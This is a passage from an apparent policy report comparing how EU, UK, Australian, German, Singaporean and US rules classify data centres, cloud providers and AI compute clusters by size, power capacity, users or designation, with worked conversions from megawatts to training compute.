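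This matters little in the EU, because both services are in Annex I and the same authority supervises them. The main difference is in which incidents companies must report. A regulation that the Commission adopted in October 2024 requires them to report a complete cloud outage if it lasts 30 minutes, but a complete loss of a data centre however short it is. If a cloud company loses a data centre and moves its customers' work elsewhere within seconds, it may have to report the loss only if the data centre counts as a separate service.

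The overlap matters more in the UK, where the two services have different regulators and reporting rules. Microsoft (2026) told the parliamentary committee examining the bill that it was unclear whether a cloud company's infrastructure counted as a data centre service, an enterprise data centre or just part of the cloud service. It warned that two sets of duties could apply to the same equipment, and asked Parliament to exclude data centres that a provider operates "as infrastructure for other regulated digital services".

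Microsoft has a good case against duplicate reports, and the data centres it wants excluded would still be regulated, because the bill makes cloud providers manage risks to all the systems their service relies on. But the exclusion would move some of the country's largest data centres from the essential class to the lighter one. The clause Microsoft drafted is also broader than its justification, which was about data centres that exist solely to deliver cloud or managed services. The clause omits the word "solely", so a company might try to use it for a building in which it also rents racks to outsiders.

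The government does not appear to have answered the proposal. According to Hansard, nobody mentioned it when the Commons committee reached the data centre clause on 5 February 2026, and the clause passed without it. Ministers did reduce duplication elsewhere. They made Ofcom the sole regulator of data centres, instead of having it share the job with the technology secretary as planned, and they kept companies already designated as critical suppliers out of the digital class. Neither change helps a cloud company that has its own data centres. A later briefing from Mondaq still describes the overlap as something to watch.

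### Counting customers or users instead

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 classes many of the same businesses according to whose data they hold. Since 2021 it has covered "critical data storage or processing assets". Equipment qualifies if a provider uses it wholly or mainly to store or process data commercially for a government body. It also qualifies if the customer is responsible for critical infrastructure and the data are "business critical". Business critical data include personal information on at least 20,000 people and information needed to run the infrastructure.

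This test does not depend on the provider's staff numbers or turnover, or on whether the service is elastic or just a locked cage of servers. The provider must know that it serves such a customer, so the Act requires infrastructure operators to tell their providers. This makes it easier to find out which small hosts matter, which is a problem for European authorities. The test also covers the risk of data theft as well as outages.

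Its weakness is that it reaches mainly direct suppliers. If a hospital buys software from a company that rents servers from another, the server company's customer is the software company. The server company may not know whose records it holds.

The EU's Digital Services Act classes online platforms and search engines by their number of users. The Commission designates a service as "very large" if it has an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Four months after designation, the service must meet stricter duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits. It loses the status if it stays below 45 million for a full year. The Act covers matters such as illegal content and advertising rather than cybersecurity, but a security law could in principle use the same method.

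Platforms must publish their own user figures every six months. People count as soon as they see content on the platform, even if they have no account and buy nothing. The fashion retailer Zalando took the Commission to court over this rule. Zalando sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it a platform. It had published a figure of about 83 million users but argued that only about 30 million should count as having seen other sellers' offers. The EU's General Court ruled against it in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen those offers.

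User numbers measure a social network's reach reasonably well but work badly for cloud services, whose customers are mostly organisations. Microsoft told the UK committee that a cloud provider often cannot know how many people use a service inside a customer's business. Even a provider with only ten customers could, if it failed, shut down half the country's pharmacies if those customers included the wholesalers that supply them.

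### One firm under each regime

Suppose the regional hosting firm has grown to 120 staff, with a turnover and a balance sheet of €20 million each. It still rents out racks in its 1.5-megawatt building, where the local hospital keeps records on 60,000 patients. It also manages the computers of several local businesses and sells private clinics a web-based booking program. The table shows how each set of rules would class these three activities if the firm operated where those rules apply.

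| | Rented racks | Managed support | Booking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIS2** | Data centre service (Annex I) | Managed service provider (Annex I) | Cloud service (Annex I), if software counts |
| **UK 2018 regulations** | Not covered | Not covered | Digital service provider, if software counts as cloud |
| **UK bill** | Essential service | Managed service provider | Digital service provider, if software counts as cloud |
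| **Australian Act** | Covered where they hold the hospital's records | Not covered, unless the firm stores or processes critical data | Not covered, unless a customer is a government body or runs critical infrastructure |
| **Digital Services Act** | No user count | No user count | No user count |

Under NIS2 the firm is a single important entity with one supervisor, and the doubt about the booking program hardly matters because the firm's other two activities already bring it under the directive. Under the UK bill the firm could have three legal statuses and two regulators. If a cooling failure took down both the racks and the booking program, the firm might have to report the same fault to Ofcom as a data centre and to the Information Commission as a cloud provider. The Digital Services Act's threshold does not apply to the firm, because providing infrastructure for other people's services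 does not make a company an online platform.

In Australia, the result depends on whether the hospital has a general intensive care unit. If it does, the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, and its 60,000 patient records are well above the threshold of 20,000. The equipment that holds the records is then covered once the firm knows what it is storing. The same would have been true when the firm had 30 staff and was too small for NIS2.

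## Power-capacity thresholds for data centres and AI compute

NIS2 began to apply to the hosting firm when it grew from 30 staff to 120, although its building had not changed. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as ministers introduced it in November 2025, would use a data centre's power capacity instead. It would cover a site that serves outside customers once its "rated IT load" reaches 1 megawatt, however few people work there. The threshold is 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner's IT needs. One megawatt is roughly the average electricity demand of 3,000 British homes.

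### How the bill measures a data centre

Rated IT load includes the electricity for servers, storage and network equipment but not for cooling. The bill defines it as the maximum power available for the IT equipment in the data centre. The UK government's factsheet instead describes it as the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation, and *Regulating data centres*, a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG, repeats that version.

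The bill's wording covers a new building that can supply 1.5 megawatts but whose first tenants draw only 0.4, while the factsheet's wording does not. If the bill passes as drafted, its wording will be legally binding. It is also easier to apply, because an engineer can read the building's capacity off the electrical plans and the operator's status doesn't change each time a tenant leaves. The drawback is that it covers half-empty buildings.

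The limit applies to each data centre separately, not to an operator's total capacity. A company with thirty scattered sites of 0.9 megawatts each, or 27 megawatts in total, would still not be covered. A "data centre" can be a group of structures or part of a building, but the clause has no test for when neighbouring buildings form a group.

The bill's definition of a data centre covers part of an office block if it has racks, power and cooling. Ordinary server rooms are out of scope because they use far less than a megawatt. Gowling WLG reads the bill as excluding small server rooms and facilities that are not purpose-built, but the clause contains no such exclusion.

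The bill is not yet an Act. On 1 December 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said that the government "will pass" it and would table another amendment committing ministers to review whether the rules should cover government services. NCC Group, a security firm, expects the bill to become law in early 2027, according to its *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today*. The data centre rules will still need secondary legislation to take effect after that, and operators will have three months from designation to register with Ofcom.

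### Why ministers chose capacity

In April 2025 the government estimated that the thresholds would cover 182 third-party sites run by 64 operators. According to the government's factsheet, ten operators earn 80% of the market's revenue and control two thirds of live capacity. Ofcom could therefore cover most of the market by designating ten companies, and the 1-megawatt threshold mainly adds about fifty smaller ones.

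The bill's explanatory notes, published by the Northern Ireland Assembly (2025), say the limits are meant to align with "EU precedent" and to balance proportionality and protection. It is not obvious which precedent they mean, since NIS2 selects data centre operators by staff and finances. The science department's impact assessment, DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), argues more broadly that voluntary guidance has failed. It cites a survey in which only 12% of businesses knew of the government's main cyber security advice. But the survey covered businesses in general, and companies whose business is running data centres are probably better informed. The whole bill, including its data centre rules, is estimated to cost just under £150 million a year.

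In committee, an MP raised the problem of small but important sites. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the definition uses capacity as a proxy. He said the bill's separate power to designate critical suppliers would "in part" cover a site below the limit if it supplies an essential service, according to Hansard.

Power capacity is a reasonable first estimate of a data centre's importance, since a site with more power can run more servers for more customers. But a threshold set between 0.8 and 5 megawatts would designate as essential a 5-megawatt data centre that renders animated films, and leave out a 0.8-megawatt one that runs an ambulance dispatch system.

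The government's main example is a poor fit for its capacity thresholds. In the heatwave of July 2022, two data centres serving Guy's and St Thomas', a National Health Service trust in London, failed. This took down most clinical IT at three hospitals and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. Because the trust ran both data centres itself on its hospital sites, the 10-megawatt threshold for own-use sites would apply, and a hospital's data centre is very unlikely to reach it. Health services already have duties under the 2018 regulations, so the trust was regulated, but the case shows that the failure of a small data centre can cause serious harm.

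Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to get round this. It is on the list that UK Parliament published in August 2026, and would let Ofcom bring a data centre under the rules "regardless of its rated IT load" if an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life. Ofcom would have to consider the site's customers and its connections to essential services. The amendment would cover the ambulance system if Ofcom knew it was there. Operators just below the limit could no longer be certain that they were exempt.

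Another clause of the same bill sets a power threshold for a risk that depends directly on power. It covers companies that remotely control household devices such as car chargers, heat pumps and batteries, once the devices could together shift 300 megawatts. An attacker who switched them all at once could destabilise the grid, and Narayan told the committee that officials had set the threshold with the National Energy System Operator at the point where this risk became unacceptable. The 1-megawatt threshold for data centres can't be derived in the same way, because the harm from an outage depends on whose data the centre holds.

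### Germany's 500,000 people

Germany's critical infrastructure ordinance, the BSI-Kritisverordnung, generally treats an installation as critical if it supplies about 500,000 people, and converts that number into a quantity that operators can measure. For waterworks, officials assume that each person uses 44 cubic metres of water a year, so the threshold is 22 million cubic metres a year.

People don't use a fixed amount of data centre capacity each year, so the digital thresholds depend much more on judgement. The table gives the thresholds that took effect in January 2022 and the share per person that each implies.

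| Service | What the operator measures | Limit | Limit divided by 500,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Power agreed in contracts | 3.5 megawatts | 7 watts each |
| Server hosting | Physical servers running, yearly average | 10,000 | One for every 50 people |
| Server hosting | Virtual servers running, yearly average | 15,000 | One for every 33 people |
| Content delivery network | Data delivered in a year | 75,000 terabytes | 150 gigabytes each |

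The earlier limits were 5 megawatts for data centres and 25,000 servers for hosting. Officials lowered both but kept the figure of 500,000 people, so they must have changed their view of how much computing a person depends on. The traffic limit is also dated, because an average German household now uses 150 gigabytes of broadband data in less than a month. A content delivery network can therefore reach the limit with far fewer than 500,000 regular users.

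Germany uses these limits to identify critical installations, whose operators count as essential whatever their size and have extra duties, such as proving their security to the authorities every three years. Operators whose installations fall below the limits can still be regulated, because Germany also applies the NIS2 size rule. A mistake in the conversion therefore matters less than it would in the UK, where a data centre below the limit has no duties under the bill unless another part of the bill applies.

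The server count works badly for AI because the ordinance counts every physical server as one, regardless of its power. A typical AI server holds eight chips and draws about 11 kilowatts, while an ordinary web server draws a few hundred watts. A company renting out 5,000 AI servers would have 40,000 chips drawing about 56 megawatts, but would be at only half the limit for physical servers. If it also owned the building, it would be at sixteen times the data centre limit.

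### Singapore's two measures

Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 that sets different licensing thresholds for data centres and cloud providers. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules with the passing* that a data centre needs the main licence if its computing equipment requires 10 megawatts. A cloud provider needs one if its revenue from users in Singapore averages at least S$100 million a year over three years. Licensees must protect their sites and systems, plan for disasters and report incidents. They face fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

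About two thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres cross the thresholds. A limit ten times the British one still covers most of the market because the country's sites are large. Together they have more than 1.6 gigawatts of capacity, an average of about 23 megawatts each.

A further licence, for energy efficiency, applies from 3 megawatts. Land, power and water are scarce in Singapore, so megawatts directly measure what the government wants to manage with this licence.

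Because of the revenue test, a cloud company can't avoid regulation by renting its data-centre space from someone else. But the test counts only revenue from users in Singapore, so a firm that rents out AI chips there to developers in California could earn billions without reaching the S$100 million threshold.

### From megawatts to training compute

None of these limits was written for AI training, but a megawatt figure converts fairly easily into training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The conversion requires assumptions about the power each chip needs, its speed, the share of that speed a training run achieves in practice, and the length of the run.

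Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, needs about 1.4 kilowatts once it has its share of the server and network equipment. It performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that, and 100 days is a plausible length. For a 1-megawatt site, the sum is:

- 1,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 700 chips
- 700 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10^17 operations a second
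- 2.8 × 10^17 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations (FLOP)

A 10-megawatt site, the British limit for own-use sites, would reach ten times as much, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. By coincidence, that is close to the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP that outside estimates give for training OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model of 2023. It is also above the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

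Newer chips do more with the same power. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which developers were installing in large numbers in 2026, needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment, and performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. It is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which developers increasingly use for much of the work.

| Chip and precision | Chips per megawatt | 1 megawatt for 100 days | 10 megawatts for 100 days |
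|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 700 | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Blackwell Ultra, 16-bit | 500 | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit | 500 | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last row assumes the same 40% utilisation, which is harder to achieve at 8 bits. Even so, a fixed limit in megawatts corresponds to more training compute with each generation of chips. A 1-megawatt site full of H100s would need over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, while one full of the newer chips could reach it in about four months.

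Converting power capacity into compute gives only an upper limit on how much training a site can do in a given time. The operator could instead use the site all year to answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. A developer could also split one training run between several sites, with some loss of speed, or run a small site for longer.

The clusters that train frontier models in 2026 draw hundreds of megawatts, so all of them would exceed a threshold of 1 or even 10 megawatts. The British thresholds are too broad to single out frontier AI. Almost none of the 182 sites they cover train frontier models, and a 300-megawatt AI cluster would be in the same class as a 1.5-megawatt building that holds a hospital's records.

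Theft is different because running a stolen model takes far less power than training it did. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte and fits in the memory of one server with eight of the newer chips. Such a server draws about 15 kilowatts. A developer could therefore keep its most valuable model at a site with less than a fiftieth of the power needed to meet the British threshold, and a thief would not need a large site to run it.

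### The American cluster limit

The United States once set a reporting threshold for AI clusters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, including its location and computing power. The rule applied only to machines in one data centre, connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. The threshold equals roughly 100,000 H100s, or 140 megawatts of IT load.

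Such a cluster could train a model using 10^26 FLOP, the order's separate threshold for reporting models, in about a month. The two thresholds were therefore consistent. Officials could use the cluster threshold to identify who was able to train a very large model and the model threshold to identify who was doing so.

Because the order's reporting threshold measured computing speed instead of power, it covered smaller sites as chips improved. With Blackwell Ultra chips at 16-bit precision, reaching 10^20 operations a second takes 40,000 chips and about 80 megawatts. The order also did not specify the precision at which to count operations. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a company counting at 8 bits would have reached the threshold with 50,000 chips. A company with 90,000 H100s in each of two cities would not have had to report either site at 16-bit precision, even if it trained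 one model across both.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make this a regular duty, with quarterly reports. It raised the network speed in the definition to 300 gigabits a second and expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies, far fewer than the 316,244 organisations in CISA's proposal for incident reports. A limit in operations per second can therefore pick out the largest AI developers and their suppliers precisely.

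In January of that year the department had also proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing power. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyber attacks. The rule had no minimum size for providers, which made sense for its purpose, since a customer who wants to avoid notice will look for a small provider.

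NIS2 and the British bill require a provider to protect its own service, whereas both American proposals would have made it a source of information about others. Providers are well placed for this because large clusters are expensive, so few companies own them. Providers also know who pays and how many chips each customer uses. They usually don't know what a customer is training, and a customer can split its work among several providers so that each sees only part of it. The identification rule also covered only foreign customers, so an American company misusing rented chips would not have appeared in any report.

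The department had not finalised either rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require the cluster reports. It left in place the identification rule's second basis, an order Trump had signed in January 2021 about foreign hackers renting American servers.

### Four companies under the British rule

An AI cluster can involve one company that owns the building, another that owns the chips and a third that owns the model. The British thresholds apply to whoever provides the physical structure and its supporting systems.

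A property company that owns a 20-megawatt data centre and rents out space in it would be an operator of essential services, because it provides the structure, serves outsiders and is far above the 1-megawatt threshold. Its security duties would cover the systems the data centre service relies on, such as those that control power, cooling and the doors.

An AI developer rents a 12-megawatt hall in the building and installs its own chips. The developer provides no structure to anyone, so on the most natural reading the rules don't cover it. But a data centre can be "part of a building", and managing a site is enough for it to count as a company's own-use site. If the developer runs the hall's power and cooling itself, the hall may therefore count as its own data centre. Twelve megawatts is above the own-use limit, so the developer could then have duties.

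A third firm owns chips, keeps them in 3 megawatts of rented space and rents them out by the hour. It probably provides a cloud service, but it is not a data centre operator. The megawatt limits don't apply to cloud providers, and small enterprises are exempt. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, a firm with fewer than 50 staff would need about 570 chips in constant use to earn €10 million a year, one of the two financial limits it must exceed to be covered. Those chips draw about 0.8 megawatts, so the enterprise-size test and the megawatt test start to apply at a similar scale.

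If the same firm leases all its chips to one developer for five years, it may not count as a cloud provider either, because a fixed cluster is hardly elastic. Ofcom would still regulate the owner of the building, but the firm would then fall outside both classes, even though it supplies more computing power to one customer than many covered firms supply to hundreds.

The last company is a laboratory with an 8-megawatt cluster in its own building, which it uses only for research. It is not covered, because the threshold for own-use sites is 10 megawatts.

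| Company | Position under the UK bill | What the duties would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the 20-megawatt building | Essential service, under Ofcom | The building's own systems |
| AI developer renting 12 megawatts | Probably outside, unless it manages the hall as its own data centre | Nothing, or the hall's own systems |
| Chip rental firm with no building | Cloud provider, if it rents on demand and is not small | The systems that run the rental service |
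| Laboratory with its own 8 megawatts | Outside | Nothing |

The duties do not clearly extend to the developer's model weights in any of the four cases. Incident reporting may go further because, according to the government's factsheet, data centre operators must also report "any other incidents" that could have had a significant impact in the UK, which might include the theft of a powerful model. But the owner of a building will rarely know that someone has copied files from a tenant's server, and an operator cannot report a theft it does not know about.

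The rule also applies only to data centres in the UK. The shadow minister, Ben Spencer, reminded the committee that a fault at an American site of Amazon Web Services in October 2025 had disrupted online services around the world. The cloud class covers the provider in such a case, but Ofcom would have no authority over the data centre itself.

### When the owner's cluster has paying customers

The 10-megawatt limit applies only if the "sole purpose" of the site is to provide IT services for its owner's undertaking. If the laboratory starts renting spare chips to a university at weekends, the site no longer meets that condition, so the limit drops to 1 megawatt and the rule covers the whole 8-megawatt cluster, not just the part the university uses. The laboratory might avoid this by moving the rented chips into a separate hall and treating the hall as its own data centre. If the hall used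 less than 1 megawatt, the rule would cover neither part.

Selling access to a model is harder to classify. Customers send questions over the internet and the laboratory's chips compute the answers. The site could still be said to serve only the laboratory, which sells a product made there. Similarly, a bank's data centre handles millions of customers' payments, but nobody would say that the bank rents out computing. Answering customers' questions could also count as an IT service to outsiders, which would give the site more than one purpose.

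The bank comparison seems better as long as customers buy only the model's answers. It weakens if they can also train their own versions of the model or run their own programs on the laboratory's chips, because they are then buying something close to rented computing. Many AI developers sell all of these from the same cluster.

A company's structure can change the result too. If the laboratory puts the cluster into a subsidiary that serves only the parent company, then on a literal reading the subsidiary is providing IT services for someone else's undertaking. The threshold would then be 1 megawatt, even though the same people use the same machines for the same research.

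This matters only for sites between 1 and 10 megawatts. Above 10 megawatts, the rule covers a site regardless of who uses it, including every cluster large enough to train a frontier model today. It is less clear whether the rule covers smaller clusters that run trained models for customers. An outage at one of these would affect customers immediately, and a copy of the model's weights must be on site for the service to work.

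## Designation of individual operators by an authority

Under some laws, an authority examines operators one at a time and designates those whose failure would do serious harm. It applies criteria set out in the law, hears from the operator and issues a decision, which the operator can usually appeal. A company has no duties under this method until an authority designates it, whereas NIS2's automatic rule requires a company to work out for itself whether the law covers it.

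An official who assesses sites individually can designate an ambulance service's small data centre and leave out a larger one that renders films. But the official must first find the site and then justify the choice to its owner.

### Critical entities in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), known as the Critical Entities Resilience Directive or CER, uses this method for physical threats such as floods, sabotage and pandemics. It leaves cyber risks to NIS2. The directive covers eleven sectors, including energy, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Member states had to assess the risks to their essential services by 17 January 2026 and use the results to identify their critical entities by 17 July 2026.

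Article 6 sets three conditions. The operator must provide at least one essential service. It must operate in the country and have its critical infrastructure there. The third condition is that an incident would have "significant disruptive effects" on that service or on other essential services that depend on it.

Article 7 lists six factors for judging how significant the disruption would be:

- how many users rely on the service
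- how far other sectors depend on it
- how badly, and for how long, an incident could affect the economy, the environment, public safety or health
- the operator's market share
- the area affected, with allowance for isolated places such as islands
- whether users have an alternative

The directive does not weight these factors. A threshold could also use some of them, such as user numbers and market share, which are easy to count. But staff numbers and megawatts do not measure whether alternatives exist. Considering alternatives could lead an authority to designate the only clinic on an island but not a larger one in the capital.

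An authority could have named the regional hosting firm when it had 30 staff, because the firm provides a data centre service, its building is in the country, and a failure would cut the hospital off from its patient records. DLA Piper's *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026) confirms that the directive has no size threshold and gives the example of a small water company that falls outside NIS2.

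However, Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure, banking and financial market infrastructure from the directive's main duties, because other EU laws already impose equivalent ones. The firm would be told that it was a critical entity and had no duties under CER, unless national law added some. But every critical entity automatically becomes an essential entity under NIS2, so designation would bring the firm, previously outside NIS2, into that directive's stricter class.

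In Ireland, the existing regulator of each sector decides which operators to designate, according to Mondaq (2026). The communications regulator handles digital infrastructure, for example. The regulators start from a national risk assessment that lists Ireland's essential services. They can ask companies for information, and a company can contest its proposed designation. Designated operators outside the exempt sectors must assess their risks, adopt a resilience plan and report serious incidents within 24 hours. These duties begin ten months after notification, so a company designated on the last permitted day and notified a month later would have until June 2027.

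Progress elsewhere is uneven, and France did not have the necessary law when the deadline passed. Its National Assembly approved a bill by 464 votes to 64 on 17 November 2026, and ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that a joint committee of the two houses still had to agree on the text.

DLA Piper expects Germany and the Czech Republic to let operators assess themselves. That would bring the automatic method back into a law based on designation, and Germany would presumably use numerical thresholds like those it already has for critical installations. The directive permits this. States must tell the Commission any thresholds they apply and the number of critical entities in each sector, but they need not name the entities. The Commission could therefore find it as hard as it did under the 2016 directive to check whether two countries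 treat similar companies alike.

The national lists will also affect how strictly the EU regulates some AI systems. The AI Act requires extra measures, such as testing and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) describes draft Commission guidelines under which a system falls into the critical infrastructure category only if the organisation using it is a designated critical entity under CER.

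One of the draft's examples is an AI system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Under this class, the same product would be high-risk in a designated company's building but not in an undesignated company's. The supplier might not know which customers are designated, because the draft does not oblige customers to disclose their status. They can instead demand a compliant product when they buy it.

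If the final guidelines keep this condition, a member state that names few operators will also narrow the AI Act's scope within its territory. Whether a state names its cloud companies will then matter too, although CER imposes almost no duties on them. The AI Act's duties for this class start on 2 December 2027, so slow states have some time to finish their lists.

### Technology suppliers to finance

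The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It also lets EU officials oversee the technology companies that those firms depend on most. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% began with failures at outside providers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026).

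The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, make designations jointly. DORA requires them to consider four criteria: how a large failure at the provider would affect financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how far those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. Indirect reliance through a subcontractor also counts.

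A 2024 Commission regulation turns these criteria into a two-step test. In the first step, the supervisors take each category of financial firm, such as banks or insurers, and calculate what share of the firms use the provider for critical or important functions and what share of the category's total assets those firms hold. The benchmark for both shares is 10%. The supervisors also count how many systemically important banks rely on the provider. In the second step, they examine the remaining candidates more closely, including how serious an interruption would be and how hard it would be for customers to switch.

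Suppose the EU had 2,000 insurers. A company that runs the claims systems of 240 of them would have a share of 12%. An AI developer whose chatbot helps staff at 1,500 insurers draft letters might have a share of zero, because insurers can operate without that help. If those insurers began using the chatbot to settle claims, the developer's share could rise to 75% even if it gained no customers.

ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, describes the first round of designations in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Supervisors used the registers of technology contracts that every financial firm must keep to identify who supplied whom. They assessed the candidates with national authorities and notified those they considered critical. A provider then has six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party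 providers under DORA?*, which also lists exemptions for providers that serve only their own group or a single country.

The supervisors published 19 names on 18 November 2025. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, identifies five of them as cloud providers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) also includes the data centre operators Equinix and InterXion, several telecoms companies and consultancies, and suppliers of financial data such as Bloomberg. The list still had 19 names in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

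No company whose main business is developing AI models is on the list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train models, but the supervisors designated the subsidiaries that sell their cloud services. A bank that uses Google's models through Google Cloud is therefore buying from a designated company, but a bank that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI is not.

For now the supervisors mostly rely on banks and insurers to oversee AI developers. Their 31 July 2026 statement on the risks of frontier AI was addressed to financial firms and not to their suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026). DORA already requires those firms to include audit rights, incident notification and other terms in their technology contracts. A large bank can probably insist on such terms, but a small insurer may have to accept the terms a leading AI developer offers.

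Designation lets the supervisors demand documents from a provider and inspect its premises. If the provider refuses, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. But they can only recommend changes to its security. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using the provider.

The supervisors' reach into the United States is uncertain. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report concern that control over cloud providers could remain limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. DORA requires a designated provider from outside the EU to set up an EU subsidiary that the supervisors can deal with, but the engineers who decide how an American cloud operates mostly work in the United States.

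Under a similar UK regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that the Treasury first consults the supplier, the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators. The Bank and the regulators then oversee the supplier, but only for the services the financial system depends on.

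The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Treasury figure that two thirds of UK firms rely on the same four clouds. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The law sets no maximum, but the government expects the total to remain small.

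Five of the nine companies on the British list belong to groups that are also on the EU list, and in four cases the legal entity is the same. The overlap suggests that authorities working from similar criteria can agree on the obvious cases, but the lists differ on less obvious ones. Form3, a payments technology company, is only on the British list, and SAP is only on the EU list. Different markets may explain this, since a payments company can be vital in London but marginal in Frankfurt.

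The British list has no specialist AI developer either. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the AI and cloud providers it considered critical to finance. The committee welcomed the first four designations in July but said the government might have to add specific AI firms as banks use AI more, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

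### Critical suppliers in the UK bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend designation beyond finance by letting regulators such as Ofcom designate "critical suppliers" of the operators they oversee. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

The minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons committee in February that a supplier must meet every condition of a five-step test to be designated. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* and a summary by Mondaq describe the conditions. The supplier must provide goods or services to an operator of essential services, a digital provider or a managed service provider. An incident in the supplier's systems must be capable of disrupting that supply, and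 the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in at least part of the UK. The regulator must also consider whether someone could manage the risk another way, for example through the customer's own duties.

A regulator looks for suppliers to designate in the information it already receives from the operators it supervises, and it can ask for more. It then investigates, notifies the supplier, and consults the supplier and any other regulators concerned. If the regulator designates the supplier, the supplier can appeal to an independent body. The regulator can withdraw the designation when the risk has gone, or when the supplier has grown large enough to come under the bill's ordinary rules for digital or managed service providers.

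Synnovis, the pathology company attacked in 2024, fits this test well because several London hospitals depended on it for blood tests and could not replace it quickly. Other cases are less clear. The shadow minister, Ben Spencer, asked whether a GP surgery could become a critical supplier to a hospital because the two share patient records. Narayan replied that the test was cumulative and declined to discuss hypotheticals. A single surgery would probably fail the test on impact, although the test's reference to "any part" of the UK could mean one town.

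Another MP, Lincoln Jopp, complained that ministers were regulating critical suppliers without knowing how many there were or what the policy would cost. Narayan expected them to be "very limited in number" and said that industry had asked for the power, but gave no cost. The government could hardly estimate one, because the bill leaves the suppliers' duties to later regulations. In its evidence to the committee, PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, objected to leaving the duties until later. If ministers were slow to write the regulations, a regulator could designate a supplier but have no duties to impose on it. Narayan said that the duties would in most cases be lighter than those in the bill.

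After that debate, the government proposed 64 amendments to the bill, Mondaq reports. According to Lord Holmes, they would create a parallel regime for high-risk vendors, and ministers could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. Regulators designate a critical supplier because customers depend on it, whereas the new regime would cover suppliers that customers should perhaps avoid.

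Singapore's parliament gave the country's cybersecurity commissioner a comparable power over cloud and data centre companies when it amended the Cybersecurity Act in May 2024. The commissioner can name a company as a major provider of "foundational digital infrastructure" if the loss of its service could disrupt a large number of businesses or organisations in Singapore. The provider must then follow codes of practice and report incidents. This test could cover a cloud company that has many customers who depend on it but earns too little in Singapore to need a licence under the October 2026 bill. It would probably miss a small host with one important customer, because the potential disruption must extend to many organisations. A British regulator could name that host if the customer were a hospital and an outage would have a serious enough impact.

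### Delay, missing information and disputes

The table compares the four European and British regimes.

| | Who decides | Main test | From law to first names | Operators named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU critical entities** | National authorities | Significant disruption to essential services | December 2022 to July 2026 (deadline) | Separate national lists |
| **DORA** | Three EU supervisors | Importance to finance and difficulty of replacement | December 2022 to November 2025 | 19 |
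| **UK critical third parties** | Treasury | Threat to financial stability or confidence | June 2023 to July 2026 | 9 |
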